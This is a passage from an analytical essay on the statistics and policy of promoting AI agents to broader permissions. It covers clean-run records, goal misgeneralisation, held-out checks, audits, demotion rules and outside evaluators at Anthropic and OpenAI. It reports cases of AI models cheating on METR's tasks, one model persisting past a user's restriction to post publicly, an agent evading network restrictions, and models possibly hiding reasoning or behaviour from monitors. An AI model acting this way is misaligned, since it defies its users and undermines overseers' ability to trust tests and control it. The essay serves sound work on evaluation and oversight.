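The same calculation supports expanding in stages. An operator who starts with 92% prior confidence and wants 95% confidence at each stage can follow 100 clean runs with 500 more. If those are clean too, the 600 runs support another 3,000, and if those are also clean, the 3,600 support another 18,000.

Going in stages means that less work is under way when a faulty agent has its first mishap, and the operator can stop before doing more. It does not make the agent any less likely to have that mishap by the end of those 21,600 runs.

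Calendar time can mislead an operator here, because the forecast covers an amount of work. Suppose ten copies of an agent run cleanly for 90 days, and prior confidence is again 92%. Those 900 copy-days support another 4,500. That is well over a year for ten copies, but only four and a half days for a thousand. For a fleet of vehicles that grows at a steady rate from nothing, Bishop and colleagues show that a clean period of length $t$ supports a further period of

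$$\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t,$$

or about 1.45 years after a clean first year when $k=5$. AI agents can multiply much faster than a factory can build cars, so a promotion that also adds copies may use up the evidence for it within days.

The method also has strict conditions. The probability of a mishap must stay the same, and Bishop and colleagues say this is certain only if neither the system nor its use changes. That may be true of a heavy truck in a mine or a crane in a factory. Consumer cars get frequent upgrades, so the model applies only to the short periods between them, unless the makers can show convincingly that each change leaves the car at least as safe. Past work must also resemble future work, so a summer of driving is a poor basis for predicting how safely a car will drive in winter.

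Assuming that the system might have no faults at all is also a problem. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for very simple systems but generally not for the control functions of autonomous vehicles, which rely heavily on machine learning. It is even less plausible for an agent built on a language model. The operator can instead assume a very low failure rate, but this works the same way only while the expected number of failures is small. If the assumed rate is 1 failure in 100,000 runs, the approximation is reasonable for the next thousand runs but useless for the next million.

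The argument also no longer holds after a single mishap, because the mishap proves that the system had a fault. Abandoning it is sensible early on, when a very safe system should have no mishaps, but doing so leaves the operator without a forecast once a large deployment has its first few failures.

Workshop slides by Lorenzo Strigini (2025) give an example of why early caution is still worthwhile. A safety analysis puts a system's chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from doubt about the analysis. After 500 clean missions, the overall chance falls to about 7 in a million, because a system with a 1 in 100 chance of a mishap per mission would almost certainly have had one by then. Strigini's example requires strict monitoring, since an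 unnoticed mishap would leave the same record as a clean mission.

Gradual exposure is therefore well justified when an operator increases only the amount of work and keeps the tasks, permissions and model version fixed, provided the operator had good reasons for confidence at the start and would notice a failure. Many promotions in trust escalation don't meet these conditions because they are meant to give the agent new permissions.

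### Carrying a record into new conditions

Even a very good record on old tasks is weak evidence of how safely an agent will behave after promotion if violations are concentrated in the new tasks. Suppose 90% of the promoted agent's work is familiar, with a violation rate of 0.1%, and the other 10% is new, with a violation rate of 5%. The overall rate is then 0.59%, nearly six times the rate in the record, and about 85% of the violations come from the new tasks.

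Engineers have tried to measure how much of a safety record still applies after a system or its environment changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that models with a constant failure rate may suit an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions. For a new version or a new environment, it treats the old and new failure rates as separate unknowns. The old evidence then counts only as far as the assessor's knowledge of how the two rates are related supports it.

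*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a new domain. In this example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old domain are worth about as much as 120 in the new one, and each additional clean scenario in the old domain helps less. With 200 clean scenarios in the new domain, confidence in the vehicle is about 84% with no old record and about 90% with 1,000 clean scenarios in the old domain.

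This exchange rate is probably more generous than it would be for most AI promotions. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total in the new domain, compared with 14% in the old one, which is why the vehicle is assumed to probably do no worse there. A promoted agent, by contrast, usually moves to harder tasks and to actions that are more difficult to undo.

A developer can at least state the conditions under which an old finding still applies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that small further improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of control. It extended this finding to a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because the new model had no changes critical to those risks in its architecture, training incentives or affordances (what a model is in a position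 to do, such as use a tool). A promotion that grants new permissions changes a model's affordances, so an operator who followed the same rule would have to ask whether the old finding still held.

Barnett and Thiergart make the general point in another paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). If a model answers 60% of the questions in a test set correctly, evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but the tasks in real work don't come from it. The paper adds that a system may behave safely in every test and still have tendencies that cause harm in a new situation.

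### Different policies with the same record

Langosco and colleagues showed how this can happen in a 2022 experiment. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles as well as before.

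Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, if the coin in a video game is at the right-hand end of every training level, an agent that learns to run to the right takes the same actions as one that learns to get the coin, so both get full marks.

A check that uses only ordinary levels can't separate these two policies. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidates seek the coin and 700 run to the right. They all pass, so 70% of the promoted candidates have the wrong goal, the same share as before selection. Raising the pass mark or adding 10,000 more ordinary levels doesn't change this, because both policies are equally likely to pass each level (a likelihood ratio of 1).

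A few informative levels, with the coin somewhere else, would help a great deal. If just 1% of levels were like this, a check of 300 random levels would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This remedy is easy in a game where everyone knows that the coin's position matters. But for an agent awaiting promotion, the informative situation may be one that its current permissions rule out, in which case even a long trial would never include it.

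More recent work suggests that safe behaviour may be especially likely to be lost in new conditions. In the 2026 comparison of safe and unsafe teachers described earlier, the safe teacher was harder to imitate mainly on new tasks, so most of the problem would not have shown up in a record on familiar ones.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a change of this kind in a real system. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to it, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

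Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, a user told it to post its results only to an internal channel, while the instructions for its benchmark task called for a public submission. The model tried for about an hour and eventually made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

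A model that stops because it respects a restriction leaves the same record as one that stops because it can't find a way around it. Their records would differ if both were persistent and skilled enough to find one. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which description fits the earlier models, but their record of following restrictions was weak evidence about a successor that could work for much longer. In the case of the public submission, a test that ended after half an hour would also have recorded no violation.

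Another gap was that many safety controls judged one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step in a long task could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The longer a model works, the more such sequences are possible.

OpenAI made several changes before it restored limited internal access:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, since its models had been worse at this.
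- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work, and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

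This is a good argument for limited exposure, because the limits and the monitoring let OpenAI find the problems and stop before giving the model to more people. The evidence for the repair is weaker, because the replay used situations that had already shaped the new safeguards and could not reproduce the original runs exactly. OpenAI reports that doing better on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in later use, which would be the more important result, but it gives no figures. It also doesn't say how many sessions the clean weeks contained, so an outsider can't work out even the simple upper limit for a clean record.

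### What counts as a clean run

All these calculations assume that someone can sort runs into successes and failures. METR (2026) showed how much depends on this sorting when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result.

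| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last figure is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. It is also unclear how much the number of cheating attempts reflects the model itself, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

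The time horizon measures capability, but a record of safe conduct also depends on how the operator counts runs that break a rule. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks properly, completes 20 by breaking a rule, and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if the operator counts the rule-breaking runs as failures, 75% if the operator leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. Under the second and third methods, the agent would qualify for promotion at a gate that requires 70%. A developer would prefer a low figure to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and a high one to show that it can handle long tasks alone.

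METR based its overall judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

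A record can also mislead by leaving out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a vehicle safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Its illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. If the log gave only the total number of failures, all four could have been missed dangers, or none. The upper limit on the rate of missed dangers, at 95% confidence, would be about three times as high if all four were missed dangers as if none were. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

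The difference between a false alarm and a missed danger matters more after promotion. While a person approves each action, a false alarm wastes time, and the reviewer may catch a missed danger. Once the agent acts alone, nobody is there to catch it. Supervision also hides what would have happened without it. If a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show braking was necessary, and if a reviewer blocks an agent's action, nobody sees what the action would have done.

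METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and other problems, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

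## Promotion rules that reduce selection for passing

An operator can weaken selection for passing by changing which checks it uses, what it records, and what it does when a candidate fails. Each change reduces some kinds of false pass but not others.

### Held-out checks used once

With a held-out check, the operator tests a candidate on scenarios that nobody has used to train, repair or choose it. This counters training pressure and the loss of reliability that comes from reusing a test. It also gives a fairer score for a candidate chosen from a large field, because luck on the old test doesn't carry over to the new one.

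The scenarios give their full benefit only once, because whatever the developer builds next can depend on the result. The operator should therefore decide before the test what counts as a pass and what will follow a failure. After the test, the operator can move the scenarios to the ordinary test set, where they still help developers find faults.

A held-out check can still miss a narrow habit, such as the deployment agent's reliance on error rates, if the check's scenarios are the same kind as the old ones.

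Single-use checks also run out. A team with 2,000 unused scenarios that uses 200 on each candidate can test only ten candidates. It can make the scenarios last longer by testing only candidates that have passed everything else, or by releasing results as sparingly as the Ladder does. It can also have software write new ones. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes how to generate scenarios from a formal description of an industry's rules. Each rule yields at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should spot a violation, with extra cases just above and below any numerical limit.

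In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios and 125 regulatory requirements, this method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented users. It also covered more than simply asking a language model for scenarios, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the requirements still went untested, and although the same generator may be able to produce almost unlimited new scenarios, they may keep missing the same requirements.

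### A log of every attempt

An attempt log lists every candidate and every run of a check, including those the team abandoned. It helps guard against candidates passing by luck, whether through retries, testing many snapshots or continuing until something passes.

The operator can use the log to demand more evidence when there have been more attempts. Suppose it allows $N$ attempts in total, and wants the chance that an agent with violation rate $p$ ever passes to be at most $\alpha$. Each attempt then needs about

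$$n\approx\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{N}{\alpha}$$

clean runs. For a violation rate of 1% and a 5% chance of error, a single attempt needs about 300 clean runs, and 20 attempts need about 600 each. So an operator who counts attempts can afford to allow some retries.

Keeping a log takes little effort, but it is hard to make it complete. An engineer who informally tries a candidate on similar scenarios has made an attempt, but may never log it. The team should open each entry before anyone knows the result, since people are more likely to forget a run that went badly. Even a complete log does not address narrow habits, because an agent with one can pass on its first attempt.

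### Discarding a failed candidate

If the operator discards a candidate that fails a check, nobody trains that candidate to pass it. But discarding candidates is expensive. In the earlier thought experiment, where the test was right 90% of the time, the developer needed an average of about 5.6 training runs to get a pass.

A developer can often discard only part of a model's training. If the ideas it is testing affect only a final stage that uses a tenth of the compute of a full run, it can go back to the snapshot before that stage and try again. The average compute needed then falls from 5.6 full runs to about 1.5. But candidates that share their early training also share any flaws that arose in it, so a later pass is weaker evidence than a pass by a model trained from scratch.

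Another compromise is to repair the cause of the failure without training on the check. The developer investigates why the candidate failed, changes something more general, and tests the result on a different held-out check. Anthropic's training on ethical advice, which looked little like the blackmail test, was closer to this approach than its training on near-copies of that test. Repairing the cause takes fewer resources than starting again, but it depends on the developer having understood the cause.

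Discarding failed candidates still leaves some selection for passing, because developers remember which ideas failed and choose the next ones accordingly. This can be useful if they drop bad training methods, but harmful if they only learn what the check detects. Setting a limit on the number of candidates in advance keeps this from going on indefinitely.

### Tests that make different mistakes

A second test helps most when it catches the unsafe candidates that the first one misses. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of unsafe candidates that each test misses, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

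$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two tests each miss 20% of unsafe candidates and their errors are unrelated, 4% of unsafe candidates pass both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. Replacing the second test with one that misses 40%, but whose errors are unrelated to the first test's, lowers this to 8%. An operator may therefore screen out more unsafe candidates by adding a weaker test of a different kind than by adding a stronger test of the same kind.

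Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for money laundering at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a UN sanctions list. A simulation then showed that the cause was a rule that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. No number of cases with plainly spelled names would have exposed this.

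An operator can estimate the correlation by running both tests on models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. This takes time and varied expertise, and planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Two tests that look very different can also miss the same flaw if neither team has thought of it.

### Random audits after promotion

In a random audit, people closely examine a sample of the work an agent has already done. This is one of the few remedies that work when an agent's good behavior depends on test-like cues, because the evidence comes from real work. Audits also cover tasks the agent first encountered after promotion.

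The drawback of random audits is that an agent can do harm before reviewers catch it. If reviewers examine 10% of runs and recognise 80% of the violations they see, they have an 8% chance of catching each violation. On average, an agent commits 12.5 violations by the time they catch one. Reviewers catch a frequent offender sooner, but after the same average number of violations. Random audits therefore suit mistakes that are small or easy to undo, while actions that could do serious damage need approval in advance.

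The operator also has to know how good its reviewers are. The planted errors that Weber and Taneja recommend can also give a rough estimate of the reviewers' detection rate. The estimate is imprecise when there are few planted errors. If reviewers catch eight out of ten, the 95% interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones.

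### Permissions that grow with comparable exposure

A clean record supports a promotion only to the extent that the new work resembles the old. An operator can therefore count only runs that used the same model version and tools as the new work, on similar tasks. Tuan and Sanyal tie each of their certificates to one version of an agent and to a stated set of permitted actions, subject areas and rules. They require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for higher levels of autonomy. This makes it harder to pass by luck, but if the extra scenarios are of the same kind, an agent that behaves safely only in such scenarios can still pass.

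The operator still needs evidence about permissions that the agent has never had. For example, an operator that wants to let the deployment agent delete old databases can first have it propose deletions for a person to approve or block, and keep a separate record of these proposals. The record should include the blocked proposals, because a bad deletion that is blocked does no damage and the agent would otherwise look harmless. The operator could then use the worst-case method for autonomous vehicles to calculate how many unsupervised deletions 100 clean proposals support, if the conditions are the same.

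This remedy counters the move to untested tasks, but its main drawback is delay. If the company deletes one database a month, collecting 100 proposals will take more than eight years. The operator then has to accept less evidence, use simulated databases, or keep approving deletions by hand. It also has to judge which runs are comparable, and a team that wants the promotion will tend to judge generously.

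### A demotion rule that misses slow decline

Demotion limits the damage from a false pass after the other remedies have failed, but it works only if the rule responds to the way conduct actually gets worse. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* shows how a sensible-looking rule can fail to do so. The policy it tests combines an agent's trust, stability and risk, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

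$$g=0.5\,T+0.3\,S-0.2\,R.$$

Five boundaries, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level after three consecutive observations at least 0.05 above its level's upper boundary. It moves down only if its score falls by more than 0.10 from one observation to the next.

Suppose a level 3 agent's score starts at 0.60 and falls by 0.09 at each observation, to 0.51, 0.42, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.15. The last score belongs in level 0, but no single drop was large enough to trigger the rule, so the agent keeps its level 3 authority.

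The researchers measured this fault in 100 simulated histories, each with 20 intervals of worsening conditions. They compared the policy with a symmetric one, which moves an agent up or down only after three observations in a row, and with one that never changes an agent's level. The table shows the average number of those 20 intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

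| Time over which conditions worsened | Policy with sudden-drop rule | Symmetric policy | No changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

The policy performed very well when conditions collapsed all at once, and it restored authority sooner than the symmetric policy did. When the same decline took 10 or 20 intervals, it demoted no agents in any of the 100 histories. It did slightly worse than making no changes, because it had promoted a few agents before the decline began.

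Because of the same memory, two agents in identical condition can have very different authority. In one of the paper's examples, two agents have the same trust, stability and risk, but the one that arrives with level 0 stays there, while the one that arrives with level 3 keeps it.

These results don't measure harm, because they come from artificial data with no real agent and were measured by the policy's own readiness score. The fault, however, follows directly from the rule. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, a second trigger based on how low the score is. If three observations in a row below 0.50 were enough for demotion, the agent in the example would lose its level when its score reached 0.24.

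A more sensitive trigger will also demote some good agents because of noise, so some useful work is lost. But a less sensitive trigger selects for agents that get worse gradually, because they keep their permissions. The log should count requalifying after a demotion as another attempt. If many copies of the agent are running, the operator has to decide whether one copy's failure should demote them all. It probably should if the fault is in the shared model.

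### A gate of 100 clean runs, revised

The effect of several remedies together depends on why candidates pass. The following example starts with the rule that an agent needs 100 clean runs, then adds an attempt log, one held-out check and random audits. It assumes that:

- Of 1,000 candidates, 600 are safe and break policy in 1 run in 10,000. Another 300 are careless and break it in 1 run in 100, on every kind of task.
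- The other 100 have a narrow habit. They never break policy in the trial, but 10% of their work after promotion is of a kind that the trial left out, and they break policy in 5% of that. Their overall rate at work is 0.5%.
- Under the original rule, a candidate gets up to five attempts and nobody counts failures. With the log, only the first attempt counts, and the operator discards candidates that fail it.
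- The held-out check has 200 scenarios and allows no violations. It exposes half of the narrow agents, which break policy in 2% of its scenarios. The other half never break policy in it.
- Reviewers audit 300 random runs of each promoted agent and recognise 80% of the violations in them. The operator demotes an agent after one recognised violation.
- Runs are independent, and no candidate changes during the process.

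A careless agent, for example, passes its first trial with probability $0.99^{100}$, passes the held-out check with probability $0.99^{200}$, and gets through the audits with probability $(1-0.01\times0.8)^{300}$. The expected number of careless agents left is therefore

$$300\times0.99^{100}\times0.99^{200}\times0.992^{300}\approx1.3.$$

The same calculation for each group gives:

| Rule | Safe agents left | Careless agents left | Narrow agents left | Unsafe share |
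|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean runs, up to five attempts | 600 | 269 | 100 | 38% |
| With an attempt log | 594 | 110 | 100 | 26% |
| With a held-out check as well | 582 | 15 | 51 | 10% |
| With random audits as well | 568 | 1 | 15 | 3% |

The original rule produces about 369 false passes, and about 17 of those agents, or about 4.5%, still have their new permissions at the end. But the operator also loses about 5% of the safe agents. If each audit takes ten minutes, every agent that gets through all 300 requires 50 hours of reviewers' time.

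The only unsafe agents the log removes are careless ones, and nearly all the unsafe agents that remain after every check have narrow habits. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the later checks detect those habits. If the held-out scenarios exposed none of them and the reviewers recognised none of the resulting violations, all 100 agents with narrow habits would remain, and 15% of the promoted agents would be unsafe. The audits also happen after promotion, so the roughly 49 unsafe agents they remove have already been working with their new permissions.

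### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Attempt logs and held-out checks are more convincing if someone outside the developer can inspect them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that developers give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to this step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt it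 too.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

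A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four evaluators. Their terms are narrower:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
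| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot does not provide employee-level access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Those practices would include how it chooses which versions to release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions. It could provide some of the evidence missing from the dispute over Claude Opus 4.

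The pilots still address some of the mechanisms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Evidence from training records and from daily use is likely to miss different problems. Transluce will examine the evaluations. OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve models, which may make the models safer, but OpenAI couldn't then treat the same measurements as a held-out check.

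Evaluators need enough time as well as access. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. This account comes from a critical Mother Jones article, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the problem in their own report.

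Developers also choose their evaluators. A company that keeps inviting back the evaluators who cause it the least trouble selects them much as a weak gate selects agents. Public statements about limits on access make this easier to notice. In its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce will report what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the pilot.

### Safety cases for training

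OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so promoting a system to a new context should require a new argument.

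One guideline applies the logic of held-out checks to a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. The automated graders that score the model's behaviour during training should not see this reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while acting as before, and monitors that read the reasoning would fail to detect the problem. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes this direct pressure, but some indirect pressure may remain because the same weights produce the reasoning and the graded actions. Developers can also reintroduce the pressure by choosing the snapshot whose reasoning looks least suspicious.

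Other guidelines address different parts of the process:

- Developers should track how often models recognise tests, and set levels that block a run.
- They should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, which would also make an attempt log harder to alter.
- Several senior staff should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run.
- Developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's outputs, such as generating training data or grading other models.

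The last two come from IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by a Chinese technology site. Tracing addresses inheritance, since a developer who discards a bad model may otherwise retain its behavior through the data it produced. Vetoes help less than one might expect from their number if every reviewer reads the same argument. A team can also rewrite a rejected safety case until the reviewers accept it, so rejected drafts belong in the attempt log too.

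The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has since described a wider process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI relies more on isolation during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. After an agent got round its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

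These are OpenAI's own accounts of its practice. Transluce's pilot, which begins in early December, will let outsiders examine at least some of the safety case documentation.

### When a new check becomes a target

Any of these remedies can become another check for candidates to pass. For example, a developer might limit how often models recognise tests, and measure recognition by what the models write. If it keeps the snapshots that mention tests least, it may get models that recognise tests less often or models that recognise them without mentioning it.

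In the worked example, suppose the developer adjusts each candidate that fails the held-out check until it passes, without making it safer, instead of discarding it. The check then removes no candidates, and the unsafe share after the audits is about 6% instead of 3%. If the developer adapts to the audits in the same way, the share returns to 26%, the same as with the log alone. A new check is therefore useful until developers adapt to it, and the operator has to replace checks faster than developers adapt. Limiting how many decisions depend on each check helps, as does investigating a failure before changing the model.

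*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed checks for the whole industry. Developers should show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer near a threshold would have a reason to prefer a version that looks weaker on perplexity, even if it is just as capable at other tasks. Using several measures, as OpenAI proposes, would make it harder to avoid the threshold this way.

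Some checks also do less harm than others when used as targets. To do well in random audits of all its work, an agent has to do work that looks good to the auditors throughout, because no part of the work is reserved for testing. That is much closer to being safe than behaving well in 200 known scenarios. But work that looks safe to the auditors may still be unsafe, and auditing a larger share of the work doesn't make that less likely.
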